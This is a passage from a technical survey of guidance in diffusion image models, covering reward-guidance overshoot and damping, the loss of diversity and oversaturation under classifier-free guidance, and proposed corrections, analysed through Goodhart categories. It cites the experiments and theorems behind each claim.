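The first reward was the average brightness inside a circle at the top right of the image minus the average brightness elsewhere. Ordinary guidance without damping brightened the circle by removing the welder described in the prompt. With damping, the welder stayed in the picture and the reward was still high.

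The second reward, blueness, was the average of the blue channel minus the averages of the red and green channels. Ordinary guidance turned a scene with an artist and candles into a flat blue image that contained neither. It also washed the orange out of a fox's fur. Damped guidance kept the artist, the candlelight and the orange fur while making the fox's sweater and the background blue.

The third reward was ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences. Ordinary guidance left out the brush in an image of an archaeologist who should have been brushing old paper. In a washed-out image of a market, guidance brightened the lamps and left the rest dull. A prompt for a split scene of a miner above and below ground produced a single dramatic scene. Damping improved all three images.

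These comparisons support the theory, but damping also weakens guidance early on, so some of the benefit could come from weaker guidance alone. As a check, the experiments included runs at a lower constant λ, and the damped runs used a nominal λ of 100, at least as high as in the ordinary runs. But σ is unknown for a distribution of images, so it has to be tuned, and it ranged from 0.05 to 0.15 across prompts. At λ = 100, guidance starts at a third of its full strength when σ = 0.1 and at less than a fifth when σ = 0.15.

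The test of mode selection used a prompt for a roadside diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER". The reward came from a vision-language model, which was asked whether the image clearly showed the word "ECLIPSE". For each condition, the average probability of a "yes" over 20 images was as follows.

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
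| Guided, one sample per step | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Guided, eight samples per step | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Guided, damped | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Ordinary guidance made the sign less legible to the same model that supplied the reward. Damped guidance made it slightly more legible than in the unguided images. When the best of 16 images was kept, the choice of guidance hardly mattered. Best-of-n also does well on time. An unguided image took 7 to 15 seconds, a guided image with one sample per step 11 to 23 seconds, and one with eight samples per step 37 to 76 seconds. In the time it takes to make one image with eight samples per step, one could generate about five unguided images and keep the best, which would probably be rated higher.

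### Limits of the Gaussian theory

The exact formulas hold for normal data and quadratic rewards, and the damping schedule also assumes equal variance in every direction. None of these conditions holds for images. The FLUX.1 experiments also apply guidance differently from the theory. They rescale the gradient to a fixed length before each push, which Dandapanthula and Boffi describe as a standard approximation for numerical stability. Rescaling removes information about how steep the reward is, and in their experience it already has a slight damping effect. The experiments also applied guidance on only five of the 28 sampling steps. The λ in these runs is therefore not the λ of the formulas, and the formulas cannot predict how far a given image model will overshoot. The theory does explain the direction of the error and why it is worst early in sampling.

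The result also applies only to guidance that estimates h from samples, which classifier-free guidance does not do. Classifier-free guidance also fails to sample from its tilted distribution, as Bradley and Nakkiran showed, but for different reasons.

### Which part of reward hacking is regressional

Each of the two normal models isolates one source of error. In the linear model, the proxy contains error and the sampler is exact, so when the proxy gains 4 and the goal gains only 2, the whole shortfall is regressional. In the quadratic model, the reward contains no error, so none of the failure is regressional. The excess movement of the mean and the extra loss of variance both come from sampler error.

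Whether that sampler error also counts as a Goodhart effect depends on the goal. If the goal is only a high reward, it does not, since the overshoot raised the reward from −0.78 to −0.16. But if the outputs should also resemble the training data, the loss of resemblance outweighed the gain in reward, so the proxy rose while the result got worse. The cause was the estimate of h, so a better reward model would not have helped.

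In the FLUX.1 images, the missing welder and artist are probably due to sampler error, because damping restored them while the reward stayed high. The blue background remained under damping, as expected when the reward is blueness. The diner is the clearest case because guidance lowered the sign's legibility as scored by the model behind the reward. The proxy did not rise, so there was no Goodhart effect of any type.

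Some of the damage comes from the reward itself, so a better sampler would not remove it. Takakura and colleagues guided two image models towards blueness with the prompt "A portrait photo of a golden-yellow lion", and used ImageReward to measure how well the images still fitted the prompt. Their regularized method gave a better trade-off between blueness and prompt fit than the plain version, but a trade-off remained. This is worse than the regressional baseline, in which the goal always rises with the proxy. Blueness conflicts with this prompt from the start, so even an exact sampler would lose some of the goal with every increase in λ.

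## Loss of diversity

Classifier-free guidance, like reward guidance, narrows the range of outputs. Ho and Salimans measured the effect when they introduced the method in 2022. They trained a model on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, at 64×64 pixels, and generated 50,000 images at each guidance weight from 1 to 5. With the label blanked out on 10 per cent of the training examples, the results included these:

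| w | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 53.7 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 |
| 1.5 | 5.74 | 119.3 |
| 2 | 12.60 | 170.1 |
| 3 | 21.03 | 225.5 |
| 5 | 26.22 | 260.2 |

Both metrics rely on Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. For each image, the network predicts a distribution over labels. The Inception Score is the exponential of the average KL divergence between these distributions and their mean. It is high when the network assigns each image a label with high confidence and the images cover many labels. With 1,000 classes, the maximum score is 1,000. A model that had memorized one perfect picture per class would reach this maximum, because the score doesn't compare images within a class.

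FID instead compares the means and covariances of the network's internal features between generated and real images. For a single feature with mean m and standard deviation s, it equals (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)². FID rises when samples are too alike, but also when varied samples have the wrong average, so the rise from 1.55 to 26.22 doesn't measure lost diversity alone. Ho and Salimans also show grids of malamute images in which the individual dogs become cleaner and the poses and settings more alike as w increases.

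Some of this narrowing is already present in the target distribution. Ho and Salimans computed the exact tilted distribution numerically for three classes, each a round normal distribution in the plane. As the guidance weight grew, each class moved away from the other two and most of its probability gathered in a smaller region. A perfect sampler would therefore also lose diversity in this example, and the question is how much further loss CFG adds.

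### Why CFG misses the tilted distribution

At each noise level, a diffusion sampler needs the score of its target distribution with that much noise added. Computing it correctly means tilting the clean distribution first and then adding noise. CFG instead adds noise first and then tilts, because it combines the scores of two distributions that already contain noise. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) stress in *What does guidance do?* that these two operations do not commute. The results agree when there is no noise and generally differ at every other noise level.

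To illustrate the difference, suppose that image brightness is normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 2 over all images, and mean 1 and variance 1 over the images that fit the condition. Tilting combines precisions, which are inverse variances. At w = 5 the tilted distribution has precision 5 × 1 − 4 × ½ = 3, so its variance is 0.33, and its mean is 1.67. Adding noise of variance 1 raises the variance to 1.33 and does not change the mean.

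CFG adds the noise before tilting, which raises the two variances to 3 and 2. Tilting then gives a precision of 5/2 − 4/3 = 7/6, so the variance is 0.86 and the mean is 2.14. At this noise level, the sampler follows a distribution that is too narrow and has too large a mean.

Bradley and Nakkiran used a Gaussian example of this kind to show that guidance gives different results with DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, and DDIM, which adds none. The table below shows the outputs at w = 5 with many small steps. The third column gives the rise in the average of log p(c|x), and the last gives the KL divergence from ordinary conditional sampling, both in nats.

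| Method | Mean | Variance | Rise in log p(c\|x) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact tilt | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| CFG with DDPM | 1.94 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| CFG with DDIM | 2.33 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 1.81 |

The exact tilt leaves one third of the original variance, DDPM leaves two ninths, and DDIM leaves one sixteenth. The gap widens as the guidance weight w increases. At very large weights, DDPM has about half the variance of the exact tilt, while DDIM's variance halves with every unit added to w.

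### Two classes that do not overlap

In one of Chidambaram and colleagues' examples, the sampler causes all of the loss of diversity, and the tilt has no effect. Two classes occupy separate intervals, [−α₂, −α₁] and [α₁, α₂]. For the right-hand class, p(c|x) is 1 throughout the right-hand interval, so raising it to a power makes no difference, and the tilted distribution is the same for every positive w. Yet stronger guidance concentrates the samples near α₂, the edge farthest from the other class.

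Noise blurs the classes into each other, so a noisy point near the middle could have come from either. Chidambaram and colleagues rewrite the guided sampler so that the extra push at a noisy point is proportional to

(w − 1) × P(other class | noisy point) × (gap between the two class estimates)

where each class estimate is the average clean output if the point came from that class. The push stays strong until the probability of the other class falls to roughly 1/w. By then it has carried the sample beyond its own interval, to a distance that grows in proportion to w. Ordinary denoising then pulls the sample back, but it reaches the outer edge so late that it has almost no time to spread inwards.

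Their first theorem makes this precise for the deterministic sampler. The output lands within 32α₂/√(ln w) of the outer edge, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in w. This distance is less than α₂ only when ln w exceeds 1,024, so the theorem describes the limit of large w. The evidence for practical weights comes from simulations, which show the same crowding at far lower weights.

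A second theorem covers two overlapping classes, normal distributions with means 1 and −1 and variance 1. For large w, a sample guided to the right-hand class lands beyond √w with probability approaching 1 exponentially fast. The exact tilt also moves outwards, but far more slowly. Its peak is at 2.45 when w is 100 and at 4.35 when w is 10,000, whereas √w is 10 and 100.

### Which classes move outwards

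With only two classes, each has an outer side, facing away from the other. *Angle Domain Guidance* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studies mixtures of many normal classes and proves an outward push only for what it calls surface classes. The mean of a surface class lies at a corner of the polytope formed by all the class means, so some plane through it has every other mean on one side. From the same starting noise, a CFG sample always ends farther outward, measured perpendicular to this plane, than an unguided sample does. In the paper's plots of four classes, samples of the surface classes move away from the data as w grows.

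An interior class has other classes on every side. If three equal classes are evenly spaced along a line, guidance towards the middle one pushes samples away from both neighbours, which squeezes the samples together without moving their average. Guidance reduces diversity for both interior and surface classes, but it moves samples to an edge only for surface classes.

The restriction matters less for ImageNet than a two-dimensional drawing suggests, because a 64×64 colour image has 12,288 dimensions, and 1,000 points in general position in that many dimensions are all corners of their polytope. Every ImageNet class could therefore be a surface class. However, text prompts nest. The average picture of a dog is a mixture of the averages for the breeds, so a broad prompt lies inside the polytope of narrower ones, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

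### A closed form for classes with several clusters

These models treat a class as a single component of the unconditional mixture. Pfrommer and colleagues reverse the picture, because real unconditional models produce much worse images than conditional ones. In their model the unconditional distribution is one normal distribution with mean μ̄ and covariance Σ. The conditional distribution is a mixture of several clusters with the same covariance, whose means μₖ all lie at the same distance from μ̄. For the deterministic sampler they obtain an exact formula for the guided outputs:

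p_w(x|c) = W(x) · Σₖ πₖ N(x; μ̄ + w(μₖ − μ̄), wΣ)

W(x) = w^(n/2) · exp(−((w − 1)/(2w)) · ‖ε(x)‖²)

Here πₖ is the share of cluster k, n is the number of dimensions, and ε(x) is the starting noise that the sampler turns into x. The length of ε(x) is measured relative to Σ.

The sum contains the magnified features, with each cluster's difference from the unconditional mean multiplied by w. The factor W concentrates the outputs, because it is largest for the output that starts from zero noise and suppresses outputs that need unusually large starting noise. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that W never gets narrower than a normal distribution with covariance Σ, however large w becomes.

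The one-dimensional example has clusters at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and an unconditional mean of 0. At w = 10, the sum puts the clusters at −30 and 30, and W trims their outer sides, which moves the peaks in to about −27 and 27. Each cluster still receives half the samples, and the total variance rises from 10 to several hundred. So the formula doesn't always imply a loss of diversity. It depends on where the clusters lie relative to the zero-noise output and on whether concentration outweighs magnification.

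Pfrommer and colleagues tested both effects on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and two ImageNet models of their own, with 10,000 images per condition and guidance weight. They sorted the unguided samples of each condition into clusters. Stronger guidance moved each cluster along the predicted axis, away from the unconditional mean, but caused no net movement along randomly chosen axes. The clusters also became skewed in the predicted direction, and their outer tails became shorter.

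The zero-noise output was harder to test because a network trained on noise often produces stripes or flat colour when it starts from exact zeros, so the experiment started from noise with its coarse structure removed. For FLUX-Klein-9B, it used prompts with two common outcomes, such as a subject that faces left or right, and kept 29 of 54 candidates. A vision-language model labelled 512 images per prompt at each guidance weight w from 1 to 12. In the five highlighted prompts, the outcome shown by the near-zero-noise image became more common as w rose, but the other outcome never disappeared. These prompts had the largest increases among those that began near an even split, so they show that the effect exists but overstate its typical size.

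Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the model. It gives the unconditional distribution the same covariance as each cluster, although that distribution should be much wider, and it treats the network as having learned the assumed distributions exactly. They also expect the account to change if unconditional models improve.

### High dimensions and many classes

Images have thousands of dimensions, and two theoretical papers examine whether the distortion persists in high dimensions. *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2026) analyses two equally likely classes, each normally distributed in d dimensions, using exact scores. The distance between the class means grows as √d, so the classes stay well separated. Guidance acts only along the line between the means, and its effect depends on the stage of sampling.

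Early in sampling, before the sample's class is determined, guidance moves it faster towards the right class. Around the time the class is determined, the guided and unguided paths converge again, because the pull of the class itself is now much stronger than the guidance term. After that, the noisy sample almost certainly belongs to its class, so the conditional and unconditional scores agree and guidance has no effect. In the limit of infinite dimension, CFG reproduces the ordinary conditional distribution at any fixed w. The exact tilt would give the same distribution, since the classes hardly overlap.

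In finite dimensions, a relative overshoot of order 1/√d remains, and the variance shrinks. In a simulation with d = 5, the spread along the line between the classes fell from 1.00 to 0.85 at w = 2.5 and to 0.83 at w = 21. With d = 200 it stayed at 1.00.

Strong guidance plainly reduces the diversity of images, which it should hardly do if they behaved like this. Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models*, trace the discrepancy to the number of classes. They place M class centres at random and write M = e^(βd). Guidance stops distorting a sample once the noise variance falls below a level of order w/β. If M grows more slowly than exponentially in d, β tends to zero and this level tends to infinity, so the sampler behaves like an unguided one from the start and the distortion vanishes. If M grows exponentially, guidance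 stops distorting the sample too late for a full recovery, or never stops.

Ventura and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data with a continuous range of conditions, CFG exaggerates the conditional mean and shrinks the variance in any number of dimensions. The brightness example above is the simplest case. They conclude that overlap between classes causes the distortion, rather than dimension itself.

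Their argument that image models have enough classes is less secure. They note that ImageNet has about 1,000 concepts and that a prompt may combine three to five of them, which allows at most 10¹⁵ combinations. The natural logarithm of 10¹⁵ is about 35, and dividing it by the 16,384 dimensions of Stable Diffusion 1.5's compressed space gives a β of about 0.002, for which the theory predicts very little distortion. For β to approach 1, images would have to vary in only a few dozen independent directions. Overlap between prompts is a more convincing explanation than the number of combinations, since prompts such as "a dog" and "a brown dog" share many pictures.

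The measured changes are in the direction the theory predicts. Ventura and colleagues generated 20 images for each of 50 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared them using features from two vision networks, CLIP and DINOv2. As w rose, the average image moved away from the unguided average and the images for each prompt became more alike. But these tests cannot separate the effect of overlapping prompts from the effect of errors in the learned scores. Pavasovic and colleagues say that a theory with exact scores doesn't explain why CFG improves images, and suspect that imperfect scores are the reason.

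### Better images without the loss

*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues) attributes guidance's improvement of image quality to imperfections in the trained networks. Training penalizes a diffusion model heavily for leaving out any training image, so a network of limited capacity spreads its probability too widely. Some samples then look broken because they fall between the regions where real images lie. The unconditional network has the harder task of covering every class, so it spreads its probability even more widely. The ratio of the conditional to the unconditional density therefore falls with distance from the real data, and guidance pulls stray samples back by moving them toward higher ratios.

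On this account, CFG improves images by moving samples away from errors that both networks share, but it also reduces variety by moving samples away from features that the chosen class shares with other classes. In a two-dimensional test with branching, fractal-like classes, CFG at w = 4 removed the stray samples but also left entire branches of the class without samples.

Autoguidance removes stray samples without reducing diversity. It replaces the unconditional network with a smaller, less trained version of the conditional network, given the same label. Both networks are therefore trained to model the same distribution, and they differ mainly because the weaker one makes larger errors. In the branching test, autoguidance removed the stray samples and kept the branches.

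On ImageNet at 512×512 pixels, the small EDM2 model had an FID of 2.56 without guidance. CFG reduced this to 2.23 at its best weight, 1.4. Autoguidance reduced it to 1.34 at a weight of 2.1, using a guiding model trained one-sixteenth as much. Autoguidance also works without labels, and it reduced the FID of an unconditional model from 11.67 to 3.86.

A control experiment supports the idea that guidance cancels shared errors. Karras and colleagues randomly switched off 5 per cent of a good model's units, which raised FID from 2.56 to 4.98. Guiding this model with a copy that had 10 per cent switched off lowered FID to 2.55. Guidance didn't help when one copy had units switched off and the other had extra noise in its input.

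Autoguidance shows that image quality can be improved with less loss of variety than CFG causes. The evidence on variety itself is weaker, because FID combines quality and coverage in one score, and Karras and colleagues did not report precision and recall, which measure the two separately. Their sample grids at w = 4 do show a much wider range of compositions than CFG produces. On a text-to-image model, CFG also simplified images towards a standard layout, while autoguidance better preserved their style and complexity.

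Another remedy keeps the unconditional network but changes the guidance weight. Pavasovic and colleagues multiply the guidance term by a power of its own size, which weakens it wherever the conditional and unconditional scores nearly agree. With the small EDM2 model, FID improved from 2.29 to 1.93, and recall rose from 0.582 to 0.631. Recall estimates how much of the variety in the real data the samples cover. But for one of their text-to-image models, recall fell from 0.569 to 0.553.

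Ventura and colleagues instead use a high weight early and let it fall below 1 later, so that the final steps push samples apart. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, schedules that kept the weight below 1 for 50 to 70 per cent of the steps produced more varied images that matched the prompt about as well. On some metrics the images were more varied than unguided ones, which is also a deviation from the conditional distribution, but towards excess diversity.

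### Classifying the loss

Manheim and Garrabrant define the proxy and the goal on states of the world, and a user can take a state to be one image or a whole batch. If a state is one image, a batch is as good as the average of its images, so 50 copies of one excellent malamute image are worth as much as 50 different excellent ones. Losing diversity then does no harm, so no type of Goodhart failure applies.

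The loss can matter a great deal when the output is a batch of images. Ho and Salimans are concerned about data in which some groups are already rare. Suppose one kind of image makes up 10 per cent of a class, and the classifier gives it half the probability it gives the rest. At w = 5 the exact tilt turns that factor of 2 into 16, as in the earlier example of two images. The share then falls from 10 per cent to 0.7 per cent, which cannot be seen from any single image.

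When a goal is defined on batches, the narrowing inherent in the tilt is a Goodhart effect. It is extremal rather than regressional because the relevant support is that of batches, even though every image can lie well inside the support for single images. If guidance draws only from the tenth of ordinary samples that fit the label best, each image is common in the data, but an ordinary batch of 50 would consist entirely of such images only once in 10⁵⁰ draws.

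The proxy sums log p(c|x) over the images in a batch and has no term for how the images relate to each other. This omission hardly matters for ordinary batches, which are all about equally varied, but it can be the proxy's main error on strongly guided ones. This is model insufficiency, the first form of extremal Goodhart. In the ImageNet sweep, FID improves slightly up to w = 1.1 and then worsens steadily, which fits this pattern, although shifts in the average image also contribute to FID. The failure is not causal Goodhart, because picking the best-fitting images from a large pool of unguided ones would narrow a batch in the same way.

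The sampler's contribution to the loss of diversity varies. In the brightness example, DDPM at w = 5 raises log p(c|x) as much as the exact tilt does at w = 9.5, and their variances are close, at 0.22 and 0.19. DDPM mostly acts like a stronger tilt, so its excess narrowing is the same type of failure, and a lower weight would largely undo it. DDIM raises log p(c|x) as much as the exact tilt does at a weight of about 12, but its variance is 0.06, compared with 0.15 for the tilt. Its mean has also passed 2, where the label is most probable. This further narrowing is sampler error, because it doesn't improve the proxy. In the example with two separate intervals, all of the crowding is sampler error, because every finished output already has p(c|x) = 1.

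Nobody has measured the two shares for real image models, but the left-or-right prompts give a hint. A prompt that doesn't mention direction should fit a picture and its mirror image equally well, so an exact tilt would preserve an even split between them. The growing share of one side in such cases is probably due to errors in the sampler or the learned scores rather than a Goodhart effect.

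## Saturated colours and contrast

As the guidance weight w rises, colours turn garish, contrast grows and bright areas lose detail. This oversaturation is visible in a single image, unlike a loss of diversity, which shows only across several. The problem appeared in early text-to-image models and persists in newer systems. *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) reports it in video models at higher weights.

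### Pixel values beyond the training range

Diffusion models that work directly on pixels store each colour value as a number between −1 and 1, with 0 in the middle of the range. Every training image stays within these limits. So does the ideal denoiser's estimate, because it is an average of training images. CFG extrapolates from two such estimates, D_c with the condition and D_u without it, and the result can go beyond the limits:

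guided estimate = D_u + w(D_c − D_u)

If a red value is 0.3 in D_u and 0.5 in D_c, the guided value is 0.7 at w = 2 and 1.3 at w = 5. The sampler builds its next noisy image from this estimate, so the network receives an input unlike those it was trained on. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), which introduced Google's Imagen, attributes the highly saturated and unnatural images that large weights produce to this mismatch.

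The simplest remedy, static thresholding, sets every value above 1 to 1 and every value below −1 to −1. Imagen needed it to avoid blank images at large guidance weights, but the pictures still became oversaturated and lost detail as the weight rose further. At each sampling step, dynamic thresholding sets s to a chosen high percentile of the absolute pixel values. If s is greater than 1, it clips the values to the range −s to s, then divides them by s. With s = 1.5, values of 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 become 0.4, 0.8 and 1. Static thresholding would turn them into 0.6, 1 and 1, which erases the difference between the two brightest. Dynamic thresholding made Imagen's pictures more realistic and closer to the prompt, especially at very large weights.

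Dynamic thresholding suits models that work on pixels. Stable Diffusion and many later models work in a compressed latent space, where values have no fixed limits to clip to. *Characteristic Guidance* (2023) states that dynamic thresholding corrects colour but not errors in what the image depicts.

### The part of the update that adds contrast

Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, looked for the cause inside the CFG update itself. With Δ = D_c − D_u, the guided estimate is D_c + (w − 1)Δ. Treating images as long vectors, they split Δ into a part parallel to D_c and a part orthogonal to it:

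Δ∥ = (⟨Δ, D_c⟩ / ⟨D_c, D_c⟩) · D_c  and  Δ⊥ = Δ − Δ∥

The parallel part is a multiple of D_c, so adding it only makes D_c longer or shorter. If it points the same way as D_c,

D_c + (w − 1)Δ∥ = [1 + (w − 1) · ‖Δ∥‖ / ‖D_c‖] · D_c

The bracket is a gain factor, like the contrast control on a screen. If the parallel part is 0.02 times as large as the prediction, the gain in one step is 1.02 at w = 2 and 1.28 at w = 15. A value of 0.8 then rises to 0.82 at w = 2 and to 1.02, which is beyond the limit, at w = 15.

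Because 0 is the middle of the range rather than black, the gain makes bright values brighter and dark values darker. It also widens the gaps between the three colour channels. Saturation here is the gap between the largest and smallest channels divided by the largest, after rescaling so that black is 0 and full brightness is 1. A muted orange with red at 0.4, green at 0 and blue at −0.4 has a saturation of 0.57, and a gain of 1.28 raises it to 0.68. Each step moves the image only part of the way to the current estimate, and the network then makes a new one, so the gains of successive steps do not simply multiply.

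Sadat and colleagues found that guidance with only the parallel part increased saturation and barely changed image quality, while guidance with only the orthogonal part improved quality without oversaturating the image. The split has to use the denoised image, because projecting onto the network's noise prediction gave almost the same results as ordinary CFG.

The parallel part can make up much of the update even when it is small compared with the image. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) measured it at 50 to 60 per cent of the update's length under autoguidance. Removing it only raised the weight at which samples became oversaturated from about 2 to between 2.5 and 3, so the gain cannot be the only cause of oversaturation in that case.

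### Results of adaptive projected guidance

The full method of Sadat and colleagues, adaptive projected guidance (APG), removes or shrinks the parallel part of the update, limits the length of the whole update, and applies "reverse momentum", which subtracts a share of the previous updates from the current one. They motivate the length limit by showing that the CFG update equals a step of gradient ascent on half the squared distance between D_c and D_u. That distance has no maximum, so nothing in the update stops the distance from growing.

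The table compares APG with CFG at the same weights. Saturation is the average over all pixels, contrast is the standard deviation of the greyscale values, and precision estimates the share of samples that look realistic. Each cell gives the CFG value, then the APG value.

| Model and weight | Saturation | Contrast | Recall | Precision | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, w = 4 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 10.42 → 6.49 |
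| DiT-XL/2, w = 4 | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.25 → 0.20 | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 19.14 → 9.34 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, w = 15 | 0.28 → 0.18 | 0.24 → 0.17 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.62 → 0.64 | 26.29 → 25.35 |

On EDM2-S, an ImageNet model, saturation fell from 0.46 to 0.33 and recall rose from 0.48 to 0.62, while precision stayed at 0.85. On Stable Diffusion XL, saturation fell by more than a third but recall barely changed.

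Projection accounts for only part of the reduction in saturation. When Sadat and colleagues left it out on EDM2-S and kept the other two changes, saturation was 0.37, compared with 0.46 for CFG. When they kept projection and dropped the length limit, saturation was 0.34. The remedies overlap, and either version removes most of the excess saturation. Recall stayed at 0.60 without projection but fell to 0.56 without the length limit, so oversaturation and lost diversity respond to partly different corrections.

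### Accumulation in smooth areas

Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, argue that the parallel part describes the problem without explaining it. They separate the network's output into low frequencies, which carry broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies, which carry edges and texture. Setting the high frequencies to zero at every step left the images oversaturated. They then split the low-frequency signal into locations that changed slowly from one step to the next and locations that changed rapidly. Setting the slowly changing locations to zero reduced the oversaturation, while setting the rapidly changing ones to zero did not and sometimes ruined the image.

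They explain oversaturation as the sum of small adjustments in the same direction. They model a pixel's final value as a starting value of 0.5 plus w times the sum of its adjustments. If each of 20 steps adds 0.01, the pixel ends at 0.7 when w = 1 and at 3.5 when w = 15. Adjustments that change sign partly cancel. The model is crude, since CFG multiplies only the difference between the two predictions by w, and the network's predictions can change when the image becomes too bright. But it explains why oversaturation spreads over large smooth areas and not along edges.

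The paper's method, LF-CFG, halves the low-frequency part of the guidance wherever the signal changes slowly. Its threshold for "slowly" is loose enough to include most of the image. With Stable Diffusion 3 at w = 10, this lowered saturation from 0.44 to 0.37. A stricter threshold, which selected only the slowest-changing locations, left saturation at 0.44. The benefit may therefore come from reducing low-frequency guidance nearly everywhere, so this result supports the accumulation theory less strongly than the zeroing experiments do.

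Both accounts attribute oversaturation to a push that repeats from step to step, find that guidance can keep its useful effect on detail without that push, and correct the sampler without changing the network. A natural image consists mostly of smooth areas, so a push parallel to the image is mostly low-frequency. APG's reverse momentum also acts directly on accumulation. At the strength used for EDM2-S, it shrinks an update that stays the same at every step to 57 per cent of its size and enlarges one that alternates in sign up to fourfold. This may be one reason why APG reduced saturation even without projection.

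The two groups' measurements agree less well. On Stable Diffusion XL at w = 15, Song and Lai measured a saturation of 0.39 for CFG, 0.36 for APG and 0.37 for LF-CFG. APG's reduction of 0.03 is far smaller than the 0.10 its inventors reported. The experiments can't have been equivalent, because CFG's FID was 113 in one and 26 in the other. On EDM2-S, Song and Lai found a reduction from 0.54 to 0.43, close to the original result.

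Average saturation is also an imperfect measure of the artifact. Song and Lai measured 0.37 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 without a prompt, 0.32 for CFG at w = 5 and 0.39 at w = 15. The right value is the average saturation of real photographs of the same subjects, and a method's result can be below or above it.

### Large sampling steps

In *Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator*, Zhang (2026) asks how much oversaturation comes from the size of the steps a sampler takes from noise to image. Zhang considers a direction in which images in general vary but images of the class do not. Near the end of sampling with guidance weight w, a step that multiplies the noise level by r should multiply the sample's deviation in that direction by r^w. DDIM, the usual deterministic sampler, multiplies it by 1 − w(1 − r).

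If a step halves the noise and w = 2, the correct step multiplies the sample's distance from the class by 0.25 and DDIM multiplies it by 0, a harmless difference. At w = 9 the correct factor is 0.002 and DDIM's is −3.5, so the sample jumps to the other side of the class and ends up 3.5 times as far from it as before. Avoiding such jumps at w = 7.5 takes about 74 steps evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, many more than most users run.

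Zhang's correction changes one coefficient. A DDIM step with CFG adds (w − 1)(r − 1)(D_u − D_c) to the conditional step, and the corrected step adds (r^w − r)(D_u − D_c) instead. The two coefficients are nearly equal for small steps. In the example with w = 9, the correction shrinks the coefficient from −4 to −0.5.

Zhang used models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, to generate 50,000 images at w = 9 in eight steps. With ordinary CFG, the worst 5 per cent of images had at least 57 per cent of their values outside the valid range. The correction reduced this figure to zero. A separate classifier recognized the intended class in 95.1 per cent of the CFG images and 94.8 per cent of the corrected ones, compared with 89.0 per cent without guidance. The correction improved FID from 27.9 to 20.9 but worsened KID, a related measure. In a smaller test on Stable Diffusion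 1.5 at w = 12, it reduced the 95th percentile of the share of pixel values at the extremes from 13.4 to 0.9 per cent. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell only from 0.320 to 0.314.

These results do not prove that step size was the cause. If it were, the corrected images should resemble those from a CFG run with very many steps. Zhang compared them with a 512-step run, and the corrected images were somewhat farther from it than the ordinary ones. The correction may work on real networks largely because it weakens the late guidance steps. Sadat and colleagues also ran CFG on DiT-XL/2 with five samplers, some designed to be accurate with few steps, and saturation was 0.42 or 0.43 with all of them. APG reduced it to 0.30–0.32.

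### Errors where the network has little training

Learned scores contain errors even when the numerical accuracy is perfect. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that for any positive error bound, however small, there are data and learned scores with error within that bound for which a large enough w sends nearly all samples outside the support. The theorem applies to a deterministic sampler with infinitely fine steps.

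The proof uses two classes spread evenly over the intervals from 1 to 2 and from −2 to −1. Strong guidance towards the right-hand class first pushes a sample past 2, the outer edge of that class, and ordinary denoising later brings it back, as described in the discussion of diversity. This return depends on the scores beyond the edge being correct. But training measures the average error over noised training data, and hardly any of these data lie that far out, so a network can be badly wrong there with almost no increase in its training loss.

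Chidambaram and colleagues construct learned scores that are exact up to a point R and wrong beyond it, where the forces on a sample cancel. A guided sample reaches R with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−(w−1)/8) and stays there. Without guidance, almost no sample would get that far, so the same error would do little harm.

The theorem shows that such errors can exist but does not establish whether trained networks make them. Its numbers are also far from those used in practice, since the proof sets R to ln(w − 1)/32, which lies outside the data only when w exceeds about 6 × 10²⁷.

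Chidambaram and colleagues looked for the effect at ordinary weights with a classifier-guided ImageNet model and 25 DDIM steps. They measured how far pixel values strayed outside the valid range before clipping. Of the weights they tried, 5 was the largest that kept values within the range, and they also thought its images looked best. At higher weights, values strayed further and visual oddities appeared. With so few steps, however, the experiment cannot separate the effect of errors in the scores from the overshooting that Zhang describes.

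Guidance can also make errors outside the tails harmful. Luo, Yao and Li (2026), in *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, study errors that move samples around without changing their distribution. Once guidance changes the distribution, the same errors carry samples from crowded regions into empty ones. They prove that, for one family of normal mixtures, this effect accounts for nearly all of the difference between learned and exact scores, measured by KL divergence, as w grows. Filtering out these errors seemed to preserve the shapes of objects in CIFAR-10 images under strong guidance, but the only evidence for this is visual comparison.

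### Whether oversaturation is extremal Goodhart

An exact sampler of the tilted distribution could never produce a pixel value above 1, because tilting cannot create images that had zero probability. Out-of-range values are therefore never regressional, but vivid colours within the range might be. If a classifier is more confident about vivid sunsets than pale ones, the exact tilt will also favour vivid sunsets. Comparing guided samples with the unguided samples that best fit the label would show how much of the vividness arises this way, but none of the studies above did this.

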